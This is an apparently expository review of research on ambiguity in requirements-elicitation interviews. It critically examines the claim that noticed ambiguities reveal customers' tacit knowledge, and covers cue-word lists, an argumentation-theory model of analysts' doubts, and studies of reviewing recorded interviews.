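A fragment is now ambiguous if the analyst either failed to access what the customer meant or could also accept another meaning. The only change from the broad definition is that the analyst must be able to accept the competing meaning, not just find it. The sentence about the bank therefore no longer counts as ambiguous, and neither does the requirement about "vector-based inputs and outputs" for readers who apply the adjective to both nouns without considering another reading.

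The formulas don't specify how to treat a fragment with several wrong readings. Gervasi and colleagues describe a customer who wanted to exchange electronic business cards between phones and had decided that each card would come with an image. When he said "it gets transferred", the analyst wondered whether "it" meant the information alone or the information and the image. The analyst ruled out the image alone as something nobody would want, and was surprised to learn that the customer wanted only the information. Compared with the image alone, the intended meaning was a correct disambiguation, which the strict definition excludes. Compared with the information and the image together, it was a case of multiple understanding, which the definition includes. One acceptable wrong reading should be enough to make a fragment ambiguous, but the formula needs an explicit "for some k′" to express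 this.

The other difficulty is whether "interpretable" refers to meanings the analyst thinks of or meanings the analyst could think of. Multiple understanding requires the analyst to think of more than one meaning and wonder which is right. The bank example seems to require only that a second meaning be possible, since Ferrari and colleagues remark that a listener would never think of the river. They reconcile the two by hypothesizing that listeners subconsciously discard the other meaning, but their interviews couldn't test this. The question matters less under the strict definition, which excludes such cases.

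### What changes when ambiguity depends on the listener

Under the definition Gervasi and colleagues use for documents, "areas" is ambiguous, but the remark about recycling fines isn't necessarily, since it may have had one meaning throughout. Even so, they judge the effects of ambiguity by how someone interprets a text. They criticise earlier work by Chantree and colleagues for separating harmful from harmless ambiguity by how readers interpret a sentence, without considering what the writer intended. In their view, an ambiguity is useful or damaging only for a particular set of stakeholders, and above all in relation to the author.

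They observe that ambiguity can also depend on the reader's purpose. A requirement that allows several designs for a feature is ambiguous to the programmer who has to build it, but if all the designs cost the same, the requirement is unambiguous to a manager who only needs a cost estimate.

Defining ambiguity by the listener's understanding includes many problems that a search for risky wording would miss. According to Elrakaiby and colleagues, the customer's choice of terms alone couldn't explain about half of the ambiguities in the interviews. Explaining those requires knowing what the analyst believed at the time.

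The framework also compares the analyst's understanding with what the customer meant, so it can classify a mistake even when every reader makes it. If the person who wrote the "water level" requirement meant the average, each engineer who assumed the minimum made an undetected incorrect disambiguation.

A drawback of defining ambiguity as a gap between speaker and listener is that nobody can establish it from the words alone. A reviewer can show that a sentence has two grammatical structures by writing them out, but showing a gap requires evidence of what the speaker and listener each had in mind. Any count of undetected incorrect disambiguations is also a minimum, because some never come to light.

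The classification may also vary with the analyst. Ferrari and Gnesi (2017), in *Interview Review*, acknowledge that different analysts might identify different ambiguities. The remark about recycling puzzled Ferrari because he believed that nobody got fines. An analyst from the customer's town would already have known about the fines, and one with no beliefs about recycling might simply have noted that they existed. Using the same analyst throughout gave Ferrari and colleagues a uniform standard for what counted as ambiguous, but it was the standard of one man who had spent years studying ambiguity.

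The definition also assumes that the speaker intends something definite, which Ferrari and colleagues treat as the correct interpretation. That is plausible for the baby swing, where the customer seems to have had changes of direction in mind from the beginning, but less plausible for the swimmer, whose requirement took shape only during the exchange. Ferrari and colleagues recognise that a customer's needs may still be vague to the customer, in which case there may be no k for the analyst to miss.

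### The customer as listener

The framework covers only cases where the analyst misunderstands the customer. Ferrari and colleagues leave out the reverse, reasoning that the relevant information comes from the customer. They concede that this isn't always true, because analysts contribute through negotiation and their own knowledge of the field. The simplification spares them from modeling the whole dialogue, and they list the customer's side among the challenges for later research.

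In the researchers' experience, customers often have trouble with technical language. They can tell when they don't know an abbreviation such as "FTP" or "SVM". Terms such as "actor", "scenario" and "model" are riskier because customers already have everyday meanings for them. To a software engineer, an actor can be any person or system that interacts with the software, so a customer who thinks only of people could confidently answer a question about actors and leave out every connected machine. In the framework's terms, this is an undetected incorrect disambiguation, with the customer as the listener instead of the speaker.

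This gap also affects the remedies for ambiguity, because the customer has to understand the analyst's question or summary before confirming or correcting it. In the fitness game, this check could easily have failed. The customer had said that players should be able to "choose" a type of character, and the analyst asked whether the player could "choose" the character. Since she had used the word herself, she might well have said yes, meaning that players shape the character by the way they train. The analyst would have taken her answer as confirmation of his own reading and stopped doubting it.

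It would have been safer to ask about a consequence of his interpretation, such as whether the player sees a list of characters before the first workout. The customer could then have rejected something concrete without relying on the disputed word.

Ferrari and colleagues suggest that a customer's confusion over something the analyst says may also be useful, because it may lead the analyst to discover technical knowledge that they had taken for granted and never explained. They report no tests of this hypothesis. They also expect the customer's difficulties to be easier to prepare for, because analysts know their own jargon and can list terms to explain before the interview. Such a list would help with the abbreviations, but less with an ordinary word like "choose", which neither person would think to include.

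## Why an ambiguity may reveal unstated knowledge, and the evidence

When a customer's remark puzzles an analyst, the customer has often left out something that would make sense of it. The signal claim, that an ambiguity noticed in elicitation tends to indicate unstated knowledge, starts from this everyday observation. Ferrari and colleagues support it mainly with examples, but their reasoning comes down to four premises:

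1. Customers have relevant knowledge that they don't state.
2. Some of what they do say depends on that knowledge.
3. An analyst who lacks the knowledge has trouble with those remarks.
4. A question about such a remark brings the knowledge out.

The claim is only about a tendency, so none of these premises has to hold every time. It matters how often each one fails and whether the analyst can tell when it does.

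### The premises

Most people in the field would agree that customers leave relevant things unsaid. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) describes stakeholders' preferences as often tacit and hard to extract. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (2021), an interview study at 12 companies, lists tacit knowledge among the challenges of elicitation, although none of the earlier studies it used for comparison had identified the problem. That omission is weak evidence against the premise, because a team can't easily report that it lacked knowledge it never knew existed. A team is more likely to notice the consequences, such as the unstable or poor-quality requirements that several of those studies did report.

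The second premise is that customers hint at what they leave out. For instance, a request to see where a bus is depends on a plan for using that information. The premise fails for any subject the customer never touches on.

A customer's remark is hard to understand when the analyst lacks knowledge that the customer had in mind when wording it. Ferrari and colleagues add that the customer may also word a remark poorly because they know how to do something but struggle to describe it, or because they still have only a vague idea of what the system should do.

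This third premise is the least secure of the four, because an analyst can be confused for other reasons, such as a muddled sentence or a lapse of attention. An analyst can also lack knowledge without being confused, as in the baby swing case, where the analyst's wrong reading made sense to him.

A question succeeds only if the customer knows the answer, can put it into words and is willing to give it. The mechanical engineer who wanted help with ordering components told the analyst that, under a recent norm, he had to search all the sellers of a component to prove that he had found the best offer. The analyst doubted that anyone could know every seller, so he asked about it. The engineer replied that the norm was changing. His answer showed that he didn't know what the norm required, so someone would have to read it or consult a person who knew it.

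Ferrari and colleagues also state formally when an ambiguous remark k can lead to tacit knowledge k*:

```
D-tacit(k*) = tacit(k*) ∧ ambiguous-strict(k)
              ∧ ¬(¬acceptable_a(k) ∧ accessible_a(k′))
```

The second line excludes undetected incorrect disambiguation because it gives the analyst no reason to ask. The formula describes when disclosure is possible, and one of its conditions is that tacit knowledge exists. It therefore doesn't imply that ambiguities usually involve tacit knowledge, and only observation can establish whether they do.

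### Three discoveries

The bus request fits the premises best. The customer already had a purpose in mind, to travel another way if the bus was stuck in traffic, and stated it when asked. An analyst who simply wrote down "show the position of the bus" would have recorded a correct requirement but would have had no reason to consider whether a traffic warning or a suggested alternative might serve the customer better.

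The swimming device is a weaker example. Nothing suggests that the swimmer already knew the device should detect changes of direction and left this out. The analyst's difficulty with the length of a lap also came from his own rough design, not from anything odd in the request. Any programmer would have had to settle the same point before building the device, though perhaps not until much later.

In the interview about diagnostic software, the analyst's questions changed the main goal of the system. The physician explained that general practitioners often can't identify a skin condition, so they send patients to a dermatologist unnecessarily. He and the analyst agreed that the system should reduce these visits. The analyst then asked which cases most often led to them. While giving examples, the physician said he often saw people whose doctor had prescribed an antihistamine when they needed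 an antibiotic.

Those doctors had made a wrong diagnosis, which is a different problem from referring too many patients. The analyst pointed out the inconsistency. After hesitating for ten seconds, the physician said that the system should above all help general practitioners recognise whether a condition could be severe, and that the number of visits was not the main objective after all.

The change could affect the whole design, because the two goals can conflict. In doubtful cases, software meant to cut referrals would discourage a referral, while software meant to catch severe conditions would encourage one.

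Ferrari and colleagues classify the new goal as an unknown unknown, meaning that neither participant knew of it beforehand. The physician's hesitation supports that reading, but he may have worried about wrong diagnoses for years without connecting them with the software. It is also unclear how much ambiguity contributed to the discovery. An ordinary request for examples produced the revealing remark, and the analyst then noticed that it didn't fit. If he had asked only about remarks that puzzled him, he might never have requested the examples.

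### The 34 interviews

These cases come from 34 unstructured interviews with 18 customers. Eleven of the customers were experts in fields such as agronomy, literature, statistics and health care. The other seven were software engineers, whom Ferrari and colleagues included because some companies have an IT specialist deal with the software supplier. Each customer brought one or more ideas for a new system.

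The participants could not use diagrams. Ferrari, the only analyst, recorded the conversations and noted the requirements and anything that struck him as ambiguous. The researchers extracted 232 ambiguous fragments, about seven per interview.

In the interviews with software engineers, interpretation unclarity and multiple understanding each accounted for 24% of the ambiguities. Acceptance unclarity about the rough design made up 16%, detected incorrect disambiguation made up 15%, and undetected incorrect disambiguation 1%. The remaining 20% were acceptance unclarities about the customer's field, the system's goals or earlier requirements.

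With the domain experts, the most common types of ambiguity were interpretation unclarity (30%) and acceptance unclarity about the field (21%). These customers used terms the analyst didn't know or contradicted what he believed about their work. Undetected incorrect disambiguation accounted for 7%.

The researchers then discussed whether each ambiguity had helped to disclose knowledge, and of what kind:

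| What the ambiguity disclosed | Software engineers | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge about requirements | 59% | 15% |
| Tacit knowledge about the field | 12% | 61% |
| Tacit knowledge about goals | 4% | 8% |
| Unknown unknowns about requirements | 16% | 8% |
| Unknown unknowns about the field | 0% | 3% |
| Unknown unknowns about goals | 0% | 1% |
| Nothing | 9% | 4% |

The small numbers in the last row are the main quantitative support for the claim that ambiguity signals tacit knowledge. But that claim is about knowledge the customer already has, so unknown unknowns don't count towards it. Without the unknown unknowns, ambiguities led to tacit knowledge in 75% of cases with software engineers and 84% with domain experts.

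The type of interviewee strongly affected what the analyst learned. The software engineers mostly wanted new consumer products, and often assumed that the analyst had grasped a requirement from the context when he hadn't. The domain experts wanted solutions to particular problems in their work, which he first had to understand. Goals seldom emerged in either group, and Ferrari and colleagues suggest that involving a business analyst might have uncovered more.

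Factors other than the customers' backgrounds may also explain these differences. The interviews with domain experts were longer on average, and most took place after the researchers had developed the first version of their framework. The researchers suggest that both factors helped Ferrari discover more of his own misreadings. His greater awareness may also help explain why the share of ambiguities that disclosed nothing fell from 9% to 4%.

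The 61% for knowledge about the field also depends on how much the analyst already knew. He could have looked up "systemic disease" in a medical dictionary beforehand instead of asking about it, but he needed a customer to tell him about the recycling fines in that customer's municipality. The percentages combine both kinds of fact.

### How much the definitions guarantee

The definition of tacit knowledge is so broad that nearly any ambiguity counts as a disclosure if it concerns the project and the analyst resolves it. The definitions therefore make a low rate of disclosure unlikely.

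The exceptions are consistent with this. When Ferrari and colleagues found that nothing was disclosed, the ambiguity remained unresolved, the customer was babbling, or the customer had in mind a technical solution that wouldn't work. The 9% and 4% are therefore roughly the shares of exchanges that were unproductive.

Ferrari and colleagues explain their claim through six examples, but the answer clearly went beyond the meaning of the disputed phrase in only some of them. The analyst already understood the request for the position of the bus and the remark about recycling fines, and his questions revealed a purpose in the first case and a local rule in the second. When he asked about "taking light into account", "create" and "areas", he learned what the customer meant by those words. The "connoisseurship method" is an intermediate case, because its meaning was a whole procedure that the system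 had to support.

Learning what a phrase means can still be valuable. If the analyst had kept his first reading of "create", the fitness game might have opened with a menu of characters that the customer didn't want. But an analyst who sees ambiguity only as a defect would also ask what an unclear phrase means. The claim that ambiguity signals tacit knowledge changes what analysts should do only if ambiguities often reveal more than what the phrase means, and Ferrari and colleagues didn't measure how often they do.

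The researchers who judged the cases had also proposed the claim, and one of them had conducted the interviews. They derived their categories from the same fragments they then counted. They acknowledge this and invite others to test the framework, but independent coders might have reached different figures. In a pilot study that Ferrari and Gnesi published with three co-authors in 2017, two of the researchers listened separately to ten student interviews and disagreed even about which remarks the student analysts had openly treated as ambiguous.

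The 232 fragments are also less informative than 232 independent observations, because they came from only 18 customers, some of whom were interviewed more than once, and a single analyst questioned them all. A few customers who spoke unclearly but explained themselves well could have raised the rate considerably.

### The missing comparison

Even if the definitions had no influence on the rate, it would not show that analysts should ask about ambiguities first. An analyst with time for one more question has to choose between an ambiguity and something else. Let A mean that the question concerns a noticed ambiguity, and K that the answer discloses relevant knowledge. If all disclosures are equally valuable, the analyst should choose the ambiguity only if:

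```
P(K | A) > P(K | ¬A)
```

For an ambiguity to signal unstated knowledge, a question about it must be more likely to reveal such knowledge than a question about anything else. The interviews provide an estimate only for questions about ambiguities. If 90% of ordinary questions, such as "What happens next?", also revealed unstated knowledge, ambiguity would be a poor guide to what to ask, but if only 30% did, it would be an excellent one. Both percentages are hypothetical, and the published results are compatible with either.

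Other questions also revealed some knowledge in these interviews. The analyst asked a routine question about file formats and learned that the art historian's pictures existed only on paper. A request for examples led the physician to mention wrong diagnoses.

The interviews also can't show how much of the customers' unstated knowledge the analyst missed. Undetected misreadings were counted only if a later remark exposed them, and subjects that customers never mentioned couldn't be counted at all. Because the interviews were simulations, no later stage of development followed in which missing requirements could be discovered. Even if every noticed ambiguity had revealed unstated knowledge, most of that knowledge could still have remained hidden.

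*How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* (2022) used a design that could help with both problems. A fictional customer studied about 50 user stories (short statements of what a user wants from a system), and each analyst then interviewed the customer twice. Two researchers compared the original stories with those that 30 of the analysts produced. The aim was to see how requirements change during elicitation, not to study ambiguity.

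The researchers knew which stories the customer had started with, so they could use the same setup to compare two groups of analysts, one following up ambiguities and the other asking the same number of open-ended questions. They could then count how many of the original stories each group recovered. This would test only part of the claim that ambiguity signals tacit knowledge, because a customer who has learned the requirements from a written list can easily put them into words.

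### Later research

The 2017 pilot was the first stage of a plan that would have tested whether questions about ambiguities are useful. Ferrari, Gnesi and their co-authors proposed that reviewers listen to recordings of interviews and write questions about anything ambiguous, for the analyst to ask at the next meeting. In the final stage, companies would use the method on real projects, and the researchers would record how useful the questions seemed at the time and how useful they proved after delivery. A start-up they consulted suspected that the method would take too much time, while a larger company with a more elaborate requirements process saw potential benefits.

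In the next stage, an experiment, 42 students reviewed recorded interviews and wrote down the questions they would have asked. The experiment ended before anyone put those questions to the customers, so it measured how many ambiguities people notice but not what they learn by asking about them. Ferrari, Gnesi and their co-authors left the link between the questions and the quality of the resulting information to the industrial study.

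No results from that study seem to have been published. No one seems to have independently repeated the 34 interviews or tested whether asking about ambiguities improves the final requirements.

Some later papers state the claim more confidently than the original evidence allows, since that evidence is a set of persuasive examples without a comparison group. Ferrari and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity cues in requirements elicitation interviews*, wrote that detecting ambiguous situations "has been shown" to help an analyst disclose tacit knowledge. *LLMREI* (2025), a paper on automating elicitation interviews with language models, fits that evidence better, saying that ambiguity can sometimes help to uncover tacit knowledge but often causes misinterpretation.

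More recent measurements bear on the fourth premise, that questions bring out unstated knowledge. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) tests software that searches for job candidates. The researchers divided each of 40 descriptions of the candidate wanted into separate constraints, about six on average, and hid a random half of them. The software recovered 13.8% of the hidden constraints when it only read the shortened request, and 67.5% when it could ask a few targeted questions.

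The conditions were ideal for questioning. A model played the recruiter. It could consult the full description and was instructed to answer truthfully, so difficulty finding words and reluctance to share information were not obstacles. Because the test compared asking questions with asking none, it also can't show which questions work best.

The experiment does, however, suggest a rival to the claim that ambiguity signals tacit knowledge. The researchers removed constraints at random, so the shortened requests were incomplete but not necessarily puzzling. The software still found much of what was missing by asking about the points that a request left most open. A human analyst could do something similar with a checklist of what such systems normally need. The checklist would also cover subjects that the customer never mentions, which ambiguity can't reveal.

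## How analysts notice ambiguity, and how much they miss

An ambiguity helps only if the analyst notices it, usually within a few seconds while the customer keeps talking, whereas a checklist works even when nothing puzzles the analyst. Researchers have tried to help analysts notice more ambiguities by listing words that often cause trouble, by modelling how a remark can conflict with what an analyst already believes, and by asking people to listen to recorded interviews again. More recently, they have begun to have language models ask some of the questions.

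### Cue words

Ferrari and Gnesi went back to the ambiguous fragments from the 34 interviews to find out which of the customers' words had caused the trouble, and offered the result as a handbook for analysts. It has five categories of cue, which Gervasi and colleagues and Ferrari's later slides illustrate:

- *Under-specified terms* name a broad class and leave out a detail that the listener needs. They include nouns such as "thing", "data" and "rule", and verbs such as "use" and "make". A customer wanted an app to monitor how she used her phone, and said it could give her "some recommendations". The analyst couldn't tell whether the app should warn her off certain apps or suggest new ones to download. She wanted the warnings.
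- *Vague terms* include "minimal", "appropriate" and the "later" in the conversation about floor plans.
- *Quantifiers* are words such as "all", "each", "some" and "both". One customer wanted an alert whenever she moved more than five metres from her phone. The system would consist of a phone app and a device that she wore, and she said, "From the device I can switch off all of them." She could have meant switching off the app and the device together, one after the other, or separately as she chose. She meant together.
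- *Pronouns* and pointing words can refer back to more than one thing. The real-estate appraiser described how she searched for similar properties and compared them with the one she was valuing, then complained, "This work takes a lot of time." The analyst assumed that she meant the comparison. When he summarised what he had understood, she corrected him: the search was the slow part.
- *Domain-specific terms* belong to the customer's field, like the art historian's "connoisseurship method" or a doctor's "herpes zoster", the medical name for shingles.

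The appraiser's case shows how much can depend on a small word. Software that sped up the comparison would have met the requirement as the analyst first understood it, but would not have solved the appraiser's problem.

The same kind of cue can lead to different kinds of misunderstanding. Ferrari classes both "recommendations" and "representative sample" as under-specified, but the analyst knew he was undecided about what the first meant and didn't notice that he had misunderstood the second. A physician who studied people's diets said that she surveyed a representative sample of the population, and he took this to mean volunteers. When she later said that people lie about what they eat, he was puzzled, because he saw no reason for a volunteer to lie. He then learned that the sample was selected at random.

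A list of cues is most useful in cases like the physician's, because it gives the analyst a reason to check a phrase even when nothing seems unclear.

Sometimes there are so many cues to ambiguity that asking about each would be pointless. The public administrator opened his interview by describing a database with several profiles of users, who could access different levels of information and carry out different operations. Almost every noun was under-specified. The analyst asked what field the system was for, and the answer, monitoring EU-funded projects, clarified most of the sentence. The users were recipients of funds, who had to document their spending, and the officer who assessed their projects.

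An analyst can also follow up on a cue without getting an answer. A biomedical engineer wanted patients to send their blood pressure readings to their doctor, and said of the current method, "There is this device." The analyst asked for its name or brand, since the new app would have to communicate with it, but the engineer didn't know the name.

### What the lists leave out

Ferrari reports in his slides that vague terms, quantifiers and pronouns account for only about 10% of the ambiguities in the interviews. Research on written requirements had focused mostly on these cues, so a program designed to check specifications would have missed most of what the analyst found unclear. Elrakaiby and colleagues found that about half of the ambiguities could not be traced to a single term, so under-specified and domain-specific terms must account for roughly 40%.

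Those figures show how often a cue was present when the analyst ran into trouble. An analyst needs to know how often trouble follows a cue, which the cue study can't show because it started from fragments that had already caused trouble. Customers say "it", "all" and "thing" constantly, nearly always without harm. Ferrari and Gnesi note that rule-based programs for written requirements raise many false alarms, flagging phrases that have only one reading in practice. In conversation, an analyst who stopped at every pronoun would soon exhaust the customer's patience. Gervasi and colleagues add that vague words are useful in speech, because hunting for a precise term would break the flow, and the context is usually clear to both people at the time.

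Some troublesome words fit none of the five categories because the customer has given them a personal meaning. In Ferrari and colleagues' interviews, the customer with the windscreen wipers used "tap" to mean the noise of tapping rather than the action. The meaning of "create" had changed in a similar way in the fitness game example.

"Tap" is neither vague nor technical, and its usual meaning suited a car well, so the analyst had no reason to doubt it. Ferrari, Donati and Gnesi have worked on detecting domain-specific ambiguities using Wikipedia pages and word embeddings, which represent a word numerically by the contexts in which it tends to occur. An analyst could plausibly use such a method to find words that engineers and doctors use differently, but not to detect a meaning that one customer improvised during one conversation, because no earlier text would contain it. The analyst would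 probably have discovered the misreading by asking what the driver does to start the wipers, or by asking the customer to demonstrate.

### A conflict between arguments

In other cases, each word carries its normal meaning but the remark still makes no sense to the analyst. The request for a train to stop within a very short distance, for example, conflicted with something the analyst believed. In the version in Ferrari's slides, the customer meant trains in shunting mode, which travel at no more than 30 km/h. No word list would have flagged the request, and someone who knew nothing about trains would have written it down without comment.

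Elrakaiby and colleagues formally modelled one such difficulty, acceptance unclarity, where the analyst understands a remark but can't accept it. In their model of the analyst's mind, a *statement* is a requirement or a fact about the customer's field, a *motivation* is a reason for it, and a *realisation* is a way it could work in practice.

Rules connect these elements. A rule such as "a, b ⇒ c" means that if a and b are true, c should hold unless there is evidence against it. Elrakaiby and colleagues treat every element and every such rule as fallible because an analyst's beliefs during an interview are only partly confirmed.

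They then translate the model into an argumentation theory, a branch of logic for reasoning with conflicting claims. The simplest form, introduced by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, consists of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. One can then calculate which arguments can be accepted together. A *preferred extension* is a largest possible set of arguments that someone could accept as a whole. The *grounded extension* is more cautious and contains only the arguments that are justified whatever else one decides.

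One of their cases concerns a system for measuring blood glucose at home. Patients would send the result to their general practitioner, who would visit them if the level was too high. The customer said that the doctor would see the notification within one or two days. The analyst thought that the doctor might be on holiday, in which case the patient could wait much longer. In the notation of the model:

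```
s1: the doctor sees the notification within one or two days
r1: the doctor might be on holiday
s2: the notification might be severely delayed    (s2 = ¬s1)

Rule:       r1 ⇒ s2

Arguments:  B1 = s1
            A1 = r1
            A2 = A1, therefore s2

Attacks:    A2 ↔ B1
```

B1 comes from the customer's remark. A1 is something the analyst already believed, and A2 is the conclusion he drew from it. A2 and B1 can't both be true, so they attack each other, as the double arrow shows. Nothing attacks A1, because the customer never denied that doctors take holidays.

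The grounded extension is therefore {A1}, and the preferred extensions are {A1, B1} and {A1, A2}. The analyst can safely believe that the doctor may be away, but has to choose between the customer's promise and his own worry about delay. He has no basis for choosing, so he asks the customer, who replies that another doctor stands in and uses the same system.

Elrakaiby and colleagues end their formal treatment at the conflict, but the reply fits the same scheme as a further argument, C. C attacks the inference from the doctor's absence to a delay, which no longer holds if somebody else is reading the messages. It contradicts neither the holiday nor the promise. Argumentation theorists call this an *undercutting* attack. Since nothing attacks C, it defeats A2, and {A1, B1, C} is the only preferred extension. The analyst can therefore keep both his belief and the customer's statement.

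He has also learned that the software must give a stand-in doctor access to the notifications of another doctor's patients. The customer presumably knew about the stand-in arrangement all along but had not thought of it as information about the system.

### When something is missing

The glucose case is an inconsistency. To represent insufficiency, where a remark contradicts nothing but leaves out a piece that the analyst needs, Elrakaiby and colleagues add four constraints that a satisfactory picture of the project must meet:

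| Constraint | What the analyst would ask when it fails |
|---|---|
| Every statement needs some realisation | How would that work? |
| Every motivation needs statements that satisfy it | How does this achieve what you want? |
| Every realisation must serve some statement | What requirement is this part for? |
| Every statement must serve some motivation | Why does this matter? |

The mechanical engineer who bought components said that he should have the name of each seller and an email address. The analyst could not see where the system would get them. In the model, the missing realisation produces the claim "unrealisable(s1)", and a strict rule then gives the conclusion that s1 can't be accepted:

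```
unrealisable(s1) → ¬s1
```

This attack goes only one way, because the claim that s1 is unrealisable counts as certain as long as the analyst knows of no way to realise s1. Unlike in the holiday example, he can't choose between two acceptable positions, so he has to set s1 aside until someone supplies the missing knowledge.

In one example of a missing motivation, a driver wanted an app to find the closest and cheapest petrol station. He said the app should consider whether he was on the motorway. The analyst couldn't see why this mattered because he knew of no connection between motorways and fuel prices. The driver explained that fuel was cheaper off the motorway.

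A missing link can also defeat the customer's own idea. The physician who studied diets wanted to know exactly what people ate, and suggested that they photograph their meals. After some discussion, she and the analyst realised that this would not work, because people lied about their diets, and someone who lies in a questionnaire can also leave a meal out of the photographs.

Of the 77 fragments that Elrakaiby and colleagues analysed, 39 were inconsistencies, 29 were insufficiencies and one was both. The other eight did not fit either category, but four of them turned out to depend on a single term and four would have needed further constraints. Almost half of the inconsistencies were between two statements, as in the glucose case, and more than half of the insufficiencies were statements that lacked a realisation. "How would that work?" is therefore probably the most useful question in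 the table for an analyst to remember.

One weakness of the model is that the researchers revised it to fit the fragments on which they checked it. Another is that its arguments are reconstructions. Ferrari, who had been the analyst, helped annotate the fragments by recalling what had puzzled him, after he knew how each exchange had ended. The reconstruction of the holiday case contains exactly the belief that explains the question, but he must have held thousands of other beliefs about doctors at the time, and the model cannot predict which of them a remark will disturb.

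The constraints would also flag too many problems if an analyst applied them literally. Early in an interview, most requirements lack a realisation because nobody has yet thought about how to build the system. All of these count as unacceptable under the model, although a sensible analyst would leave most of them for later. The model explains the logic of a question well, but it gives little help in deciding which questions are worth the customer's time.

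### Listening to the interview again

Ferrari, Gnesi and three co-authors proposed another way to catch ambiguities, which is to review recorded interviews. A reviewer can stop and think without keeping a conversation going.

They first tried the idea on student interviews at Kennesaw State University in the United States. Thirty-eight students took part in pairs, one playing a customer with an idea for a new system and the other an analyst. The researchers chose ten of the 19 recordings at random, and Ferrari and a professional analyst reviewed them separately. Each reviewer noted which remarks they found ambiguous and which ones the student analyst seemed to have found ambiguous, judging by the student's questions.

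The reviewers and student analysts identified 82 ambiguities between them. The reviewers alone noticed 38 (46%), the student analysts alone noticed 23 (28%), and both groups noticed 21 (26%). One student customer wanted an app that would send text messages at a set time, and added that it could do "quick text". A reviewer asked what quick text was. Earlier, the student analyst had asked why the customer needed scheduling at all, a need one reviewer had accepted without question.

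Ferrari, one of the reviewers, had researched ambiguity for years, while the students had attended a two-hour lecture on interviewing, and many of them barely questioned what their customers said. It is therefore unsurprising that the reviewers found many ambiguities the students had missed. The reviewers also differed from each other. One noted 27 missed ambiguities and the other noted 18, but only seven of the 38 distinct ambiguities were noted by both.

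### The experiment with 42 students

The follow-up experiment replaced the expert reviewers with students and used a simpler procedure. Thirty undergraduates from Kennesaw State and twelve master's students from the University of Technology Sydney held 21 interviews. Each customer spent a week thinking of a mobile app that could be built for $30,000. The researchers set this limit because some customers in the first study had proposed virtual reality tools and multiplayer games. The analyst then had half an hour to learn enough to write a first list of requirements.

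Two people reviewed each recording. One was the analyst, who marked which ambiguities they had raised at the time and which questions they now regretted not having asked. The other was a student who had played the customer in a different interview and knew nothing about this one. The researchers had found their formal classification too slow to use while listening, so they told reviewers to stop the recording whenever they would have wanted to ask one of six kinds of question:

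| Question | What prompts it |
|---|---|
| What does X mean? | The listener did not understand the words. |
| What is the purpose of X? | The listener sees no reason for it. |
| Can you say more about X? | The remark was too general. |
| You said X, but what about Y? | The remark contradicts an earlier one, or the listener's view of the problem. |
| Do you mean A or B? | The remark has more than one possible meaning. |
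| I thought that by X you meant Y. Was I wrong? | The listener doubts an earlier interpretation. |

An analyst could use the same table during an interview. The last question is the hardest to remember because it concerns something that seemed settled.

The students found 32% of the ambiguities during the interviews and the remaining 68% only on review:

| Who noticed the ambiguity | Share of the total |
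|---|---|
| The analyst during the interview, and nobody else | 30% |
| The analyst during the interview, and the outside reviewer | 2% |
| The analyst on review, and nobody else | 26% |
| The outside reviewer, and nobody else | 37% |
| The analyst on review, and the outside reviewer | 5% |

In more than three quarters of the interviews, the analyst noticed fewer than half of the ambiguities that were eventually found. The number noticed during an interview ranged from zero to twenty.

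Of the ambiguities found on review, the 26% that analysts found by replaying their own interviews are the best evidence of real oversights, because the same person, with much the same knowledge, noticed a problem they had missed in conversation. But being told to look for questions may have led analysts to raise some unnecessary ones.

The 37% that only outsiders noticed are harder to interpret, because an analyst who had correctly understood a remark that puzzled an outsider missed nothing. The recordings were audio only, so an outsider might, for example, ask about a term that the customer had explained with a gesture. Ferrari and Gnesi had warned in the first study that problems the analyst and customer had solved by other means could reappear on the recording. The third question in the list, a request for more detail, could also apply to almost anything a customer says in a first interview.

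### What the small overlap means

Most strikingly, the students seldom agreed. The outside reviewers noticed only about one in nine of the ambiguities that the analysts found, whether in the interview or on review. Software inspectors sometimes use such an overlap to estimate how many faults remain. If the outsiders also caught only one in nine of the ambiguities the analysts missed, the true total would be about four times the number that the two groups reported between them.

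The calculation is reliable only if every recording contains a fixed set of ambiguities. Unlike a fault in code, ambiguity in an interview depends on what the listener knows, so each new reviewer introduces new ambiguities as well as another chance of finding existing ones. A fifth or tenth reviewer might keep adding to the list without revealing anything that the analyst had misunderstood. The 68% is the share of recorded questions that came up late. For the same reason, it can't be read as the share of misunderstandings that an analyst overlooks.

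Low agreement may also arise because individual reviewers are inconsistent. A student who reviews the same recording twice, a month apart, might stop at different places each time. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't show whether an outsider contributes a different perspective or just another attempt at the same review.

The statistical tests don't settle the matter. For instance, the researchers tested the hypothesis that outsiders found an average of zero ambiguities that the analyst had missed during the interview. They took its rejection to mean that the outsiders had not found these ambiguities by chance. But a count can't be negative, so an average of zero would require every reviewer in every interview to find nothing new. Each outsider had found at least a couple, so the data had already ruled out the hypothesis before the test. Stopping at random would also have produced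 an average above zero. A more informative test would have compared outside reviewers with analysts who listened a second time, or with two outsiders working on the same recording.

### Two universities

Among the Kennesaw State students, 35% of the ambiguities came to light only during the interview, compared with 8% among the Sydney students. The researchers suggest that training explains the gap, because the Kennesaw State course had emphasized ambiguity more.

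If they are right, teaching analysts about ambiguity may help them more than any later review, and cost much less. But the groups also differed in other ways. The Kennesaw State students earned marks for the exercise, while the Sydney students were unassessed volunteers. One group was made up of undergraduates and the other of postgraduates. Only six of the 21 interviews took place in Sydney, so one or two quiet analysts could have lowered its figure considerably. Students were also not assigned at random to the two kinds of training, which an experiment on training would require.

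### The cost of a second hearing

In the first study, reviewing 2 hours and 37 minutes of recordings took Ferrari 5 hours and his colleague more than 8. They spent part of that time deciding which formal category each ambiguity belonged to. The students, who only had to write down questions, took about twice the length of the interview, although many did not record their times.

For a half-hour interview, two reviews at that rate would take about two hours in total. That is little work compared with building the wrong feature, but the reviews produce only a list of questions, whose value is unknown because nobody put them to the customers. Counting the questions gives "What is quick text?" the same weight as one that changes the purpose of the whole system. A shorter list of better questions might be more useful, but the students had no instructions to rank theirs.

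Ferrari and Gnesi suggest that people with particular knowledge of the customer's field, or with none, might make better reviewers than others. Someone from the field would notice an omission, such as who replaces an absent doctor, while an outsider would be more likely to ask what a familiar term means. The companies that the researchers consulted wanted reviewers from their own staff, to protect their customers' confidentiality.

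### Language models as interviewers

Elrakaiby and colleagues hoped their model would lead to computer agents that detect ambiguities automatically. In 2017 they thought full automation was impossible, because it would have required software that could work with the meaning of what people say. They planned to automate some steps and leave the rest to people.

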